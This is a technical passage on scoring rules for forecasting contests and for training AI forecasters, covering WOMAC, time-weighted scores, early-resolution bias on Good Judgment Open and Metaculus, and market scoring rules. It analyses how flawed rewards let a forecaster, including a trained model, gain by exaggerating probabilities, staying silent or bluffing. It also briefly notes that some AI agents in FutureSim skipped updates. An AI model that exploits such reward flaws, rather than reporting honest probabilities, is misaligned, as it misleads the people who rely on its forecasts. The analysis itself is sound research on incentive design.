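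Srinivasan and colleagues propose a contest without a lottery, WOMAC (Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd). It compares each forecaster's reports with the average report of their most accurate peers instead of with the outcomes. If an event with a true probability of 5% happens, a forecaster who reported 6% gets a heavy penalty in an ordinary contest but almost none under WOMAC. The researchers tested WOMAC on two past competitions, one with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions, and the other with 304 forecasters and 58 questions. In both, forecasters' WOMAC scores on some questions predicted their Brier scores on other questions better than their Brier scores on the original questions did.

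That is good evidence that WOMAC identifies skill more efficiently, but old forecasts can't show how contestants would behave under the new rule. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under certain assumptions if the organiser scores forecasts against the true probabilities, but they have no such proof for the peer average that WOMAC uses. As in training on market prices, a forecaster with better evidence than its best peers scores higher by matching their average. Srinivasan and colleagues think forecasters are unlikely to guess their peers' reports, because the rule selects those peers for their accuracy against real outcomes.

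### What a trainer needs from these designs

A contest organiser needs a lottery because it can't split one prize. A developer training a model can instead reward each forecast with its own score. Replacing that score with a win or loss in an ELF lottery would leave the best report unchanged but add a lot of noise to the reward.

Suppose the true probability is 80% and a developer wants to find out whether reporting 80% or 95% gets a higher reward on average. With Brier scores, the average difference is twice its standard error after about 110 questions. With wins and losses in ELF lotteries against a rival who reports 90%, this takes about 16,000 questions. The developer could avoid the lottery's noise by using the chance of winning as the reward, but for ELF that is just the peer score divided by n, plus a constant. The lottery also protects against risk aversion, but this kind of training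 doesn't need that protection because it already aims for the highest expected reward.

These designs matter when someone has to choose one model from many, for example to supply a company's forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues suggest I-ELF for hiring a forecaster, assuming that accuracy on past questions carries over to future ones. Being chosen is then an indivisible prize, which gives outside developers a reason to tune their models for the contest. A developer choosing among its own models can avoid this problem by training each one on a plain proper score and comparing their total scores on new questions, as long as the results don't feed back into training. In the earlier example with ten forecasters and 1,000 questions, comparing total scores would find the best forecaster 99% of the time, compared with 12% for I-ELF.

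Some systems choose one model's forecast for each new question. Komiyama and colleagues adapt I-ELF to this setting by redrawing the lotteries for all past questions before each choice. Their version assigns penalty points and selects the model with the fewest. Honest reporting remains strictly optimal even for a forecaster that plans many rounds ahead, provided it treats the questions as independent.

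The drawback of this design is its higher regret, the amount by which the system's total penalty exceeds that of the best single model. With T questions and N models, the bound on its regret grows roughly as √(TN), whereas the bound for Multiplicative Weights, which is only approximately honest, grows as √(T log N). Going from 10 models to 1,000 therefore multiplies the first bound by 10 and the second by only about 1.7. Komiyama and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that any exactly honest design must have the higher regret.

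## Weighting forecasts by how early they are made

A forecast is more useful a month before an event than an hour before it, but a contest that scores only the last report gives forecasters no reason to report early. Some organisers average a forecaster's score over the whole time a question is open, so an early forecast counts for longer. Others ask for a forecast in every interval and give the early intervals more weight. A designer can also give a bonus for committing to an answer early. Averages and preset weights keep honest reporting optimal, while some early bonuses reward exaggeration. All of these rules also affect whether and when a forecaster should answer.

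### Averaging over time

In an essay on its scoring choices, Metaculus says it averages scores over time because it wants to publish accurate forecasts at every moment, and averaging rewards people for updating. But someone with good judgement who forecasts once and never returns may score poorly because the forecast goes out of date. A forecaster who expects to be away for a week should still leave its honest belief in place, because its current belief is also the average of the beliefs it expects to hold later.

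Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *FutureSim*, applied time-averaging to AI agents. Their simulation replays the news from January to March 2026 day by day while agents forecast 330 events, such as who will become Nepal's prime minister. An agent thinks up its own possible answers and gives each a probability. Its Brier skill score (BSS) for a question is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors over the answers it named and the correct one. A certain and correct forecast scores 1, a certain and wrong one scores −1, and no forecast scores 0. The time-weighted score is

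TW = 100 × Σ_q (1/|T_q|) Σ_{t ∈ T_q} BSS_t(q),

where T_q is the set of days on which question q is open and BSS_t(q) is the score of the forecast in place on day t.

Suppose a question is open for ten days and an agent gives 40% to a single answer. If the answer is correct, the agent earns 64 points by forecasting from the first day and 32 by forecasting from the sixth. If it is wrong, the agent loses 16 points with the earlier start and 8 with the later one. Starting on the first day doubles the possible gain and loss but doesn't change the best probability to report.

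Goel and colleagues told the agents to maximize this time-weighted score, but their main results use the plain average BSS and the share of questions on which the agent's top answer was correct. BSS and the time-weighted score can rank agents differently. On a ten-day question, an agent that assigns 40% to the correct answer throughout has a final BSS of 0.64 and a time-weighted score of 64. An agent that makes no forecast until the last day and then assigns 90% to the correct answer has a final BSS of 0.99 and a time-weighted score of 9.9.

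Metaculus has considered several ways to spare forecasters from constantly updating. One counts only the forecast in place when the site first reveals the crowd's prediction, and another counts only the forecast in place 10% of the way through a question's life. Under either rule, honest forecasting is still optimal at the chosen moment, but nobody gains by updating afterwards.

Another idea is to weight each question by how long the forecaster had a forecast standing on it. In Metaculus's example, a forecaster has averaged +20 over 40 questions and joins another halfway through, scoring +20 at every moment after that. If the missed half counts as zero, the overall average drops to 19.8. With the proposed weights it stays at 20, assuming the forecaster covered the first 40 questions in full. The change would stop penalising latecomers, but it would also remove the reward for starting early,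 so forecasters could raise their average by joining each question only once they had an advantage.

### Weights that fall with time

Infinite Games set its weights explicitly. It divided the life of each event into n intervals, numbered from k = 0, and required a forecast in each. The weight of interval k was

w_k = exp(1 − n/(n − k)).

With six intervals, the weights are as follows.

| Interval | Weight | Share of the total |
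|---|---|---|
| First | 1.000 | 34.1% |
| Second | 0.819 | 27.9% |
| Third | 0.607 | 20.7% |
| Fourth | 0.368 | 12.5% |
| Fifth | 0.135 | 4.6% |
| Sixth | 0.007 | 0.2% |

The first three intervals carry about 83% of the weight, and the first half's share approaches 87% as the number of intervals grows. But Infinite Games published this formula in a project description that says later forecasts count more. That statement is probably wrong, since the roadmap on the same page lists weights that decrease exponentially until the settlement date. A miner who believed the statement would have focused its research on the intervals that counted least.

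### Why preset weights keep reports honest

Suppose a forecaster reports p₁, p₂, …, p_T on T dates and receives the total of w_t × S(p_t, x), where S is a strictly proper score, x is the outcome and each weight w_t is a positive number set in advance. On date t the forecaster's information supports the probability q_t. Its expected total is then

w_t × [q_t S(p_t, 1) + (1 − q_t) S(p_t, 0)] + the expected score from all other dates.

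If today's report affects nothing later, the last term does not depend on it. The weight multiplies the score equally under both outcomes, so the bracket alone determines the best report. Because S is strictly proper, that report is q_t. The same argument applies on every date, even though the forecaster's beliefs differ between dates and every report is scored against the same outcome.

The argument fails if rivals can copy an early forecast, or if the weights depend on the outcome, which can happen when a question ends early. It doesn't matter whether the weights favor early or late forecasts. *SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) gives less weight to distant questions on the grounds that they are noisier. A question that resolves in d days has a weight of 1/(1 + 0.04d), so one that is 25 days away counts half as much as one that resolves immediately. These weights are harmless,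 but the score they multiply is 1 minus the absolute error. For a yes/no question, that is the probability given to the outcome, which is not a proper score. Wang and colleagues found that the models' ranking stayed the same when they rescored the answers with the Brier and log scores. This supports the ranking, but a model trained on the absolute error would still learn to push its probabilities toward 0 or 1.

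Weor time-based weights change how much effort a miner should put into each forecast. In the six-interval example, a given improvement in the first forecast counts about 148 times as much as the same improvement in the last. A miner that pays for every search therefore has an incentive to do its research at the start and then resubmit the same number. Its later forecasts would honestly reflect what it had read but would be out of date.

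Choosing which dates or questions to score is also a form of weighting, with weights of one and zero. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the collection of past Polymarket events on which AlphaBet trained. An event with n candidate days gets about √n forecast dates, but always between three and ten, so that long-running events don't dominate. Each event's life is divided into one period per forecast date, and one date is picked from each period, favouring days when the market moved sharply or there was a lot of news.

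They also remove events whose actual outcome the market had already priced as nearly certain. Read literally, this filter depends on the outcome. Of 200 events priced at 97%, about 194 will happen, and the filter would drop those and keep the six or so that don't. A model trained on the remaining events would learn to be underconfident about near-certain ones. The size of the effect depends on how many such events the filter removed.

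### Bonuses for committing early

Suppose a designer adds a bonus when the option given the highest probability turns out to be correct, and makes the bonus smaller each day. If the bonus doesn't depend on how high that probability is, adding it to a strictly proper score leaves the honest report optimal, because an honest report already gives the most likely option the highest probability. The bonus alone is not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes an option has an 80% chance of being correct would earn the same bonus by reporting 51%, 80% or 99%.

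A forecaster can gain by misreporting when the bonus also depends on the reported probability or multiplies the score. The table shows the best report for a forecaster who believes "yes" has an 80% chance.

| Reward for an early forecast | Best report |
|---|---|
| 1 − Brier score, plus a flat bonus if the top answer is correct | 80% |
| 1 − Brier score, multiplied by 1.5 if the top answer is correct | 86% |
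| 1 − Brier score, plus 0.05 if the correct answer had at least 90% | 90% |
| Log score, plus the probability given to the correct answer | 87% |

The multiplier in the second row is a weight that depends on the outcome. In the third row, raising the report from 80% to 90% loses 0.01 on average and gains 0.04.

The last row resembles a reward that researchers have used to train a crop classifier. *Early Classification for Agricultural Monitoring from Satellite Time Series* (2019) adds an earliness reward equal to the probability assigned to the correct class times (1 − t/T), where t is the current time and T the end of the season. Suppose this reward and a log score have equal weight, and there are only two classes. If the evidence supports 80% for one class, the best report is 87% at the start, 84% halfway through and 80% at the end. The exaggeration is greatest early on, when the evidence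 is usually weakest. It matters less for a crop map, where only the label has to be right, than for a forecast used as a probability.

Subtracting a constant penalty for each step before the forecast avoids the distortion. *Early Classifying Multimodal Sequences* (2023) trains a classifier with this penalty and a log score when it stops. The penalty doesn't depend on the outcome or the reported probability, so it affects only when the classifier stops. If the evidence supports 70% now and will support either 90% or 50% after one more step, waiting improves the expected log score by 0.10, so the classifier should wait if the penalty per step is smaller than that.

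A flat bonus for a correct top answer changes the timing in the same way. With the same beliefs and the Brier score, waiting improves the expected score by 0.04. The forecaster has a 70% chance of earning the bonus on either date, so it should commit now if the bonus will shrink by more than about 0.057. Its report of 70% is honest, but if the rules forbid revisions, it can't submit the better forecast it would have made later.

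### What silence scores

When a forecaster can choose not to answer, the score for not answering matters as much as the weights. If that score is zero and the reward is the negative Brier score, not answering beats any uncertain forecast, as shown earlier, and scoring over many dates adds to the loss from answering. The table compares several rules for a forecaster who honestly reports a belief of 80%.

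| Rule | Score for silence | Expected score for an honest 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Negative Brier score, silence counted as zero | 0 | −0.16 |
| Metaculus Baseline score | 0 | +28 |
| FutureSim, one named answer | 0 | +0.64 |
| Infinite Games, older Brier version | 0, the worst possible | +0.84 |
| AlphaBet | −2, the worst possible | −0.32 |

Infinite Games gave a missing forecast the worst possible score, and kept this rule when it switched to peer scores, so miners never gained by withholding a forecast. Under the older version, a blind guess of 50% scored 0.75. The penalty also applied to miners whose servers broke. A miner that missed the first of six intervals would get the worst score on 34% of the total weight. The rule also makes it harder to spot miners that know nothing, because they have to submit a number anyway.

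Under FutureSim's rule, an honest forecaster never lowers its expected score by answering. Goel and colleagues' proof that the score is proper also shows that an honest forecast's expected score is the sum of its squared probabilities, which is never negative, while silence scores zero. Silence is better only for a badly miscalibrated forecaster. An agent that names one answer does worse than silence on average when its stated probability is more than twice the answer's true chance. For example, an answer with a stated probability of 50% and a true chance of 20% scores −0.05 on average.

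Many of the tested models were overconfident, and all except GPT-5.5 began the simulation with a negative average BSS, so their early forecasts lowered their time-weighted scores. These models could have scored better by waiting, but lowering their probabilities would have helped more.

One model, Qwen3.6 Plus, forecast only 36.7% of the questions, while every other model forecast all of them. This fits the incentive to stay silent but is weak evidence for that incentive's effect, because Goel and colleagues hadn't trained the model on this score and it also took the fewest actions of any model. In early runs, the Qwen and DeepSeek models forecast on the first day and then skipped ahead, until the researchers changed the prompts to encourage updates.

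Giving zero for no confidence can also discourage attempts at hard questions, even when abstaining isn't optimal. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give one answer and its probability, using a Brier-based reward that also gives zero for no confidence. If the best answer has a 5% chance of being correct, an honest forecast earns only 0.0025 on average, so training barely favours it over giving up. They found that this reward alone reduced exploration on hard questions, so they added a reward for a correct answer. If that adds one point, the expected reward at 5% rises to 0.0525, and it is still best to report the honest probability.

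### Waiting under a peer score

If a peer score gives zero for days without a forecast, a forecaster maximizes its expected score by forecasting only when it expects to beat its rivals' average score. Suppose that, for the first 20 days of a 30-day question, a model's forecasts are typically 20 percentage points from the probability that all the evidence supports, while its rivals' are 10 points off. On the Brier scale, the model's expected peer score is 0.1² − 0.2² = −0.03 a day. By day 21, public news has led everyone to the same forecast, so the expected score is zero from then on. Averaged over the 30 days, the model's expected score is −0.02 if it starts on the first day and zero if it waits until day 21. A model exactly as accurate as its rivals has an expected score of zero whenever it starts, so it has no incentive to start early or late.

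The model has more to gain by waiting if it will later see the crowd's forecast, which is usually more accurate than the average member's. Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast at the start of many tournament questions. Its older prize rule multiplied a forecaster's share of the prize by their coverage of the question, and Metaculus could also make the hidden period count for half or all of that coverage. A forecaster who waited for the crowd's forecast could then get at most half the coverage, or none.

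FutureSim's peer score for agent a subtracts the other agents' average before averaging over time:

TWPeer_a = 100 × Σ_q (1/|T_q|) Σ_{t ∈ T_q} [BSS_{a,t}(q) − average BSS_t(q) of the other agents with a forecast in place].

If no other agent has a forecast in place, the average counts as zero. An honest agent that answers first therefore keeps its full expected BSS until another agent submits a forecast.

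Goel and colleagues leave some doubt about how an agent is scored before it makes a forecast. In their formula, an agent that hasn't forecast has a BSS of zero, so its score is minus its rivals' average. An honest forecast is then always at least as good as waiting. But the instructions given to the agents describe a comparison only on days when an agent holds a forecast, which suggests that an agent without one scores zero. In that case, an agent with no advantage over its rivals should wait.

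### Training on several dates

AlphaBet avoids the timing problem by having the model forecast each event on a fixed schedule, so the model can't choose its dates. Ye and colleagues score each date separately with the negative Brier score and weight all dates equally. A missing answer receives the minimum score of −2 plus a format penalty. During training, the algorithm compares 16 rollouts on the same question and date, so it never compares an early forecast with a later one.

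To test whether using several dates per event helps, Ye and colleagues trained another version on the same 1,028 events with only one date each, split evenly among early, middle and late dates. The multi-date version was trained on 3,965 event-date pairs. Its Brier score on new events was 0.626, compared with 0.668 for the single-date version. The improvement was largest for early forecasts.

| Time before resolution | Improvement in Brier score |
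|---|---|
| More than 14 days | 0.072 |
| 7 to 14 days | 0.051 |
| 3 to 7 days | 0.035 |
| Less than 3 days | 0.017 |

Training on several dates can therefore improve early forecasts even when all dates are weighted equally. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the multi-date version was also trained on almost four times as many distinct forecasting tasks.

When a model can carry notes forward, scoring each date separately gives it no reward for writing notes that improve later forecasts. Ye and colleagues trained a version that kept a notebook between dates, but each date's reward applied only to what the model wrote on that date. The notebook version scored slightly worse than the one without memory, 0.630 against 0.626, and they suggest the missing reward as a plausible reason.

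Passing later rewards back to earlier dates would credit useful notes, but it could break the assumption that today's report affects nothing later. Goel and colleagues found that earlier forecasts can affect later ones. When they started several agents from the weakest agent's forecasts, none recovered enough to reach an average BSS of zero, although stronger ones had done so from their own forecasts. If a model's later forecasts stay close to its earlier ones, a reward for the whole sequence could favour an early report that improves later forecasts over an honest one.

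No published system appears to train a language-model forecaster on an earliness-weighted reward. The rewards in Xu et al.'s survey use outcomes or market prices, and *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) adds rewards for following a rubric. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five proper scores, each given as a single reward at the end of an attempt. Training with earliness-weighted rewards is established in the neighbouring field of early classification, where a system watches a series of measurements and decides when to label it. *Early Classification of Time Series* (2024), a survey, describes several reinforcement-learning methods that trade accuracy against earliness. *End-to-end Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Environments* (2026) penalises delay and wrong labels separately. Its system outputs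 a label instead of a probability, so the reward has no stated confidence to distort.

A developer who wanted a forecasting model to be accurate earlier could multiply each date's reward by a preset weight. In a set-up like AlphaBet's, this would make the training updates larger for early dates without changing the best report. The weight would have almost no effect if the algorithm divided each group's rewards by their spread, because it would scale the rewards and the spread equally.

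## Questions that can end early

The question "Will the minister resign before 1 July?" can resolve Yes as soon as the minister resigns, but it can't resolve No until July. If a platform averages a forecaster's daily scores over the days the question was open, each day's forecast counts for more when the question closes early, which happens only if the answer is Yes. This extra weight on Yes outcomes makes the forecaster's best early report higher than their belief.

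### A two-day example

Suppose a question asks whether an event will happen within two days. The event has a 20% chance of happening on the first day and, if it doesn't, a 20% chance on the second. The forecaster reports a probability each morning. The honest forecast on the first morning is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. The table shows how much that forecast counts in each case.

| What happens | Probability | Weight if the score is averaged over the days open | Weight with score truncation |
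|---|---|---|---|
| Yes on the first day | 20% | 1 | ½ |
| Yes on the second day | 16% | ½ | ½ |
| No | 64% | ½ | ½ |

When the score is averaged over open days, the weighted probabilities on the first morning are 0.2 × 1 + 0.16 × ½ = 0.28 for Yes and 0.64 × ½ = 0.32 for No. By the formula for outcome-dependent weights, the best report is 0.28/0.60, or 46.7%. This lowers the expected Brier penalty for the whole question from 0.220 to 0.213. On the second morning, the forecaster knows that the question will last two days whatever happens, so the honest forecast of 20% is still best.

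Score truncation always divides by the two scheduled days and counts the time after an early Yes as zero. The first forecast then has a weight of ½ in every case, and the best report is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.32), or 36%. Zero is a perfect Brier score, so an early Yes gives the forecaster a perfect score for the second day. That doesn't distort the first forecast, because the forecaster gets the zero whatever it reported. Adding up the daily scores without dividing them would work equally well and wouldn't require a scheduled close.

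The incentive to exaggerate is much stronger on longer questions. The next table keeps the overall chance at 36% but spreads it over more days, with the same risk on each day the question is still open.

| Length of the question | Best report on the first day |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 46.7% |
| 10 days | 64.4% |
| 30 days | 71.6% |
| 100 days | 77.0% |
| 365 days | 80.9% |

On the year-long question, the first day's forecast makes up the whole score if the event happens that day, but only 1/365 of it if the answer is No. A forecaster who follows this incentive starts far too high and comes down too fast, as the gap between the best report and the honest forecast narrows toward the deadline. On the 100-day question, the honest forecast on day 11 is 33% and the best report is 57%. By day 51 they are 20% and 26%, and by day 91 they are 4.4% and 4.6%.

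If only a No can come early, as when a question asks whether the minister will still be in office on 1 July, early reports are too low instead of too high. Early resolution causes no bias when its timing is unrelated to the answer, for example when organisers bring a football match forward by a week.

### The defect in Good Judgment Open's score

Sempere and Lawsen found this flaw in the scoring rule of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site that runs on Cultivate Labs software. The site averaged a forecaster's daily Brier scores and multiplied the result by the share of the question's open days on which they had a forecast in place. If a question scheduled for 100 days ended after ten, the site credited someone who had forecast on all ten days with 100% participation instead of 10%.

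In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening at the end of two weeks. If it doesn't happen then, it won't happen at all, but the question stays open for the rest of the year. The first two weeks make up the whole score if the answer is Yes and 2/52 of it if the answer is No, so the best early report is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) ≈ 74%.

Reporting 74% instead of 10% reduces the expected penalty from 0.081 to 0.026. The distortion can be greater. If an event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question and no chance after that, the best first-day report is about 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen print 99.86%, but their formula gives 88%.) They point out that a question about nuclear war asked at the start of the Cuban missile crisis would have had this structure, at a time when honest probabilities would have been especially valuable.

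As evidence from real forecasts, Sempere and Lawsen cite a question on whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand before 23 April 2021. The crowd's early forecasts look too high compared with simple models in which the chance falls steadily as the deadline nears, one of which starts at 66%. With daily scoring over about six months and a constant daily risk, 66% would be the best opening report for someone who believed the chance was about 24%. But the crowd may have overestimated the danger to Prayut, and one question isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Sempere and Lawsen don't think forecasters exaggerated on purpose. Forecasters may have learned from their scores that high early forecasts scored well, or those who happened to make them may have risen in the rankings.

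The company behind the site, Good Judgment Inc, told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem. It said it had raised the issue during the forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, but other participants voted not to correct the rule. It also said its superforecasters used a private platform with a proper score.

This raises a question about one of the tournament's best-known lessons, that pushing a crowd's average towards 0% or 100% (extremizing) improves it. Sempere and Lawsen show that the flawed rule can reward extremizing even when the original probability was right. If an event has a 60% chance of happening halfway through a question and no chance afterwards, reporting 75% in the first half gives an expected penalty of 0.150, compared with 0.168 for an honest 60%. They guess that the effect on the tournament's findings was small. Another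 reason to think so is that when only a Yes can come early, the flaw always pushes reports upwards, so it rewards extremizing for forecasts above 50% and penalizes it for those below.

The formula was still in use in late 2020. *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) gives the Cultivate Labs score, which subtracts the median forecaster's Brier score from the forecaster's own each day, sums the differences, and divides by the number of days on which people could forecast. Subtracting the median doesn't remove the flaw, because the divisor still depends on when the question ends.

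Schuler and colleagues objected instead that the score penalizes a bad forecast more the earlier it is made. They proposed weighting the error on day t by √t, so that later errors count more, and dividing the total by the sum of the weights. If that sum covers only the days the question was open, this weighting makes the early-ending problem slightly worse. In the two-day example, the best first-day report rises from 46.7% to 50.1%.

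It is unclear whether Good Judgment Open has corrected its public score since then. Sempere and Lawsen also examined CSET-Foretell, which ran on the same software. The question no longer matters for that platform because it eventually became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has closed and is now a read-only archive.

### Truncation on Metaculus

Metaculus' *New scoring system* (2016) announced that an overhaul of its points had fixed a concern about early resolutions. Metaculus' current scores use truncation, which it explains with the question of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. Without truncation, a forecaster could start near 100%, since only a Yes can come early, and lower the forecast towards the end.

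Sempere and Lawsen recommend the same remedy under the heading "Do not truncate the participation rate", meaning that the site should keep counting participation against the full scheduled period. Confusingly, Metaculus calls this score truncation.

The drawback is that forecasters who are right can get small scores. Suppose someone reports 80% when a year-long question opens, and the event happens a tenth of the way through the year. The forecast would have scored +68 Baseline points over the full year, but the final score is only +6.8. This puzzled new users often enough that Metaculus added an explanation to its FAQ. Raising the score to +68 to make it feel fairer would bring the flaw back.

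Truncation can't correct for a forecaster's own impatience. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading CSET-Foretell forecaster on whether the US government would bring an antitrust case against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. The forecaster expected a lot of points if the question resolved Yes, and doubted they would still care about their forecasts by the time it could resolve No. If a forecaster believes the probability of a Yes is 20% but cares half as much about the score after a No, their best report is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 33%, even under a truncated score.

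### Dividing by a date the agent can see

FutureSim, the simulation in which AI agents forecast news events day by day, divides each question's total by the number of days until it resolved. This resembles the Good Judgment Open rule, but Goel and colleagues show the agents each question's resolution date from the start. An agent therefore knows the divisor when it forecasts, and the divisor is the same whatever the answer turns out to be. The agent does best by reporting its honest probability given everything it knows, including the date.

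A question's resolution date can reveal its outcome. Suppose candidate A has a 50% chance of winning an election outright on day 10, and otherwise B will win a run-off on day 40. If agents can't see the resolution date, A's victory carries four times as much weight in the score as B's, so their best early report for A is 80%. Showing them the date makes the score proper, but it also lets them infer from a date of day 10 that A won.

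Hiding the actual resolution date distorts the reports only when the date depends on the answer, and in that case showing it reveals something about the answer. An organiser who can't be sure the two are unrelated should show the scheduled deadline instead and divide the score by the number of days until then.

This is a real concern for FutureSim because Goel and colleagues later moved each question's date to the earliest day on which public evidence would have settled the answer. They discarded a question about which country a regional health body would review alongside the United States in April 2026. A model with web search concluded that the answer had been clear since the previous November. A revised date therefore reflects how events unfolded. For a yes/no question with a deadline, a date well before the deadline would often mean the answer was Yes. FutureSim mostly avoids this by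 asking for names, such as that of Nepal's next prime minister. Knowing that the swearing-in took place by 6 March doesn't identify the winner, although it may make candidates who could take office quickly seem more likely.

### Training only on resolved questions

A developer can introduce the same bias without averaging over time, by collecting only questions that already have answers. Suppose a year-long question has a 20% chance of resolving Yes in its first six months and, if it doesn't, a 20% chance in the next six. The developer has 1,000 such questions that opened a year ago and 1,000 that opened six months ago.

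| Questions | Resolved Yes | Resolved No | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened a year ago | 360 | 640 | 0 |
| Opened six months ago | 200 | 0 | 800 |
| All | 560 | 640 | 800 |

If the developer trains only on the 1,200 resolved questions, 46.7% of the answers are Yes, although the true chance at opening is 36%. The two-day example also gave 46.7%, because there too an early Yes had twice the weight of any other result, as a Yes in the first six months does here. A strictly proper reward can't correct this, because the model still learns to match the wrong frequencies in its training data.

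A model that sees the deadlines may learn that a distant deadline means the answer is Yes, because every resolved question whose deadline is still in the future has the answer Yes. Its forecasts of real future events could then be far too high.

Existing datasets contain questions of this kind. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) examines a dataset that included questions resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, whatever their deadlines. One question was whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036, which could have resolved by January 2024 only as Yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% of the questions in another dataset were trivial for anyone who knew when they had resolved.

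If 3.8% of a training set were early Yes answers and the rest had a 36% Yes rate, the overall rate would rise only to about 38%. That rise understates the problem because the errors would be concentrated among questions with distant deadlines.

Paleka and colleagues focus mainly on testing, where a forecaster can exploit these questions if it knows when the test is taking place. Their example is a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster tested on it in 2025 could rule out a Yes, because the question could not have resolved that way until 2026, when she would have turned 100. In training, the model doesn't need to deduce this, because the rewards push it towards the more common answer.

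The remedy they recommend for tests also works for training data. Developers should keep a question only if enough time has passed to confirm whichever answer is true. In the example, this discards all 1,000 newer questions, including the 200 that have resolved, and restores the Yes rate to 36%. The filter has to use each question's scheduled deadline, because filtering by whether a question has resolved caused the bias.

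A developer who doesn't want to lose so much data could instead ask about shorter periods. All 2,000 questions have completed their first six months, and 400 of them resolved Yes in that time, which gives an unbiased rate of 20%.

Short deadlines limit the bias that early Yes answers can cause. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* describes a training set of 7,076 yes/no questions about news from July 2024 to January 2026, most of them asking whether something would happen by a stated date. The forecasts look 7 to 90 days ahead, and the model sees the scheduled close. The paper describes how ambiguous questions were removed but not how early Yes answers were handled. If the developers resolved the questions after the last deadline had passed, there is no bias. Otherwise, it could affect only questions from roughly the last three months of a 19-month period. The Yes rate of 27%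 doesn't rule out a bias, since the true rate could be even lower.

Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on later events may carry that knowledge into its forecasts of earlier ones. That is a reason to train on questions in the order in which they resolve, but with the 1,000 older questions from the example, this would put all 360 Yes answers before all 640 No answers. The developer would first teach the model to expect a Yes and then have to undo it. Sorting by deadline avoids this, but the developer has to wait for the deadline even when the answer is already known.

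## Forecasters who can see and influence one another

Preset time weights keep forecasts honest only if today's report has no effect on later reports. On a public platform it usually does, because other people see the forecast and revise their own. The first forecaster can then come back and profit from their mistakes. Even under a strictly proper score, a forecaster can therefore gain by misleading the others or by telling them nothing.

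### Paying for the improvement

The economist Robin Hanson's market scoring rule keeps one public forecast that anyone may change. A trader who moves it from r to p receives

S(p, x) − S(r, x)

once the outcome x is known, where S is a strictly proper score. Suppose the forecast stands at 60% and a trader moves it to 80%. Under the log score the trader gains 0.288 if the event happens and loses 0.693 if it doesn't. A trader who believes 80% therefore expects to gain 0.092.

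A sponsor can run the same rule as a market in shares that pay $1 if the event happens. At a scale of $100 per point, the trader buys about 98 shares for $69, which raises the price from 60 to 80 cents. Each trader's payment cancels part of the next one's, so the sponsor pays only for the difference between the opening forecast and the last one. On a yes/no question that opens at 50%, the sponsor pays at most 0.693 points, or $69.

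*Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (Anunrojwong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) points out that someone who trades only once can't influence the previous forecast's score, which is subtracted from their own, so they do best by reporting honestly. Repeating the current forecast earns nothing, so the rule doesn't reward copying. The incentive to report honestly can fail when a trader can return.

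### Alice, Bob and Alice again

Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, study a market with three trades. In their example, Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin in private, and the market forecasts whether both coins landed heads. The forecast opens at 25%. Alice trades first, then Bob, then Alice again, and each trade is scored with the log score.

If Alice is honest, she moves the forecast to 50% when she has heads and to 0% when she has tails. Bob can then work out the answer. But suppose Alice has tails and moves to 50% anyway. If Bob trusts her and has heads, he moves to 100%. Alice knows the answer is no, so she moves the forecast back to 0%. Bob's loss and Alice's gain are then infinite, so he can't safely trust her completely.

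Chen and colleagues work out an equilibrium for a simplified game in which Alice must open either honestly or as if she had heads. When she has tails, she bluffs one time in three. Bob allows for this, so when he has heads he moves from 50% to 75% instead of 100%. Alice with tails then expects to gain 0.288 from either opening. She gains it at once if she opens honestly. If she bluffs, she first loses 0.405, but half the time Bob has heads, and she gains 1.386 by correcting his 75%.

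If the rules also let Alice leave the forecast at 25%, she can do better still.

| Alice's opening | Alice's expected profit | Bob's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, and Bob trusts her | 0.216 | 0.347 |
| Bluffs on a third of tails, and Bob allows for it | 0.288 | 0.275 |
| Leaves the forecast at 25% | 0.347 | 0.216 |

The two profits add up to 0.562 in every row because Alice's last move always brings the forecast to the right answer, so bluffing and silence only shift money from Bob to Alice. Until that last move, the public is worse off because the forecast it sees contains less of what Alice knows, or none of it. Alice doesn't need to convince Bob in advance that she will keep quiet. Anunrojwong and colleagues prove that the disclosure policy she would choose if she could commit to it is also, up to a negligible error, part of an equilibrium when she can't.

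### When it pays to speak first

The result reverses if Alice and Bob hold a different kind of evidence. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and each of them has a private indicator that is right 80% of the time. Given the outcome, the indicators' errors are independent. Alice's expected score is 0.193 if she honestly moves the forecast to 80% or 20% at the start, and only 0.127 if she waits until Bob has traded. If she bluffs by reporting 20% when her evidence supports 80%, and Bob believes her, she loses 0.079 on average, even counting what she gains by correcting him later.

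Each of the two indicators partly predicts the other, so whoever trades first collects the payment for the information the indicators share. The coins are independent, but knowing how one landed is worth more to someone who already knows how the other landed.

Chen and colleagues prove that, under the log score, whether immediate honesty is an equilibrium depends on how the traders' signals are related. If the signals are independent given the outcome, immediate honesty is an equilibrium, and under mild conditions it is the only one in a market with a fixed number of moves. If the signals are unconditionally independent and each always adds information to the others, honesty is not an equilibrium when any trader trades more than once. Under these same signal conditions, if the market has no fixed last move, no equilibrium reveals all the traders' information after a finite number of trades.

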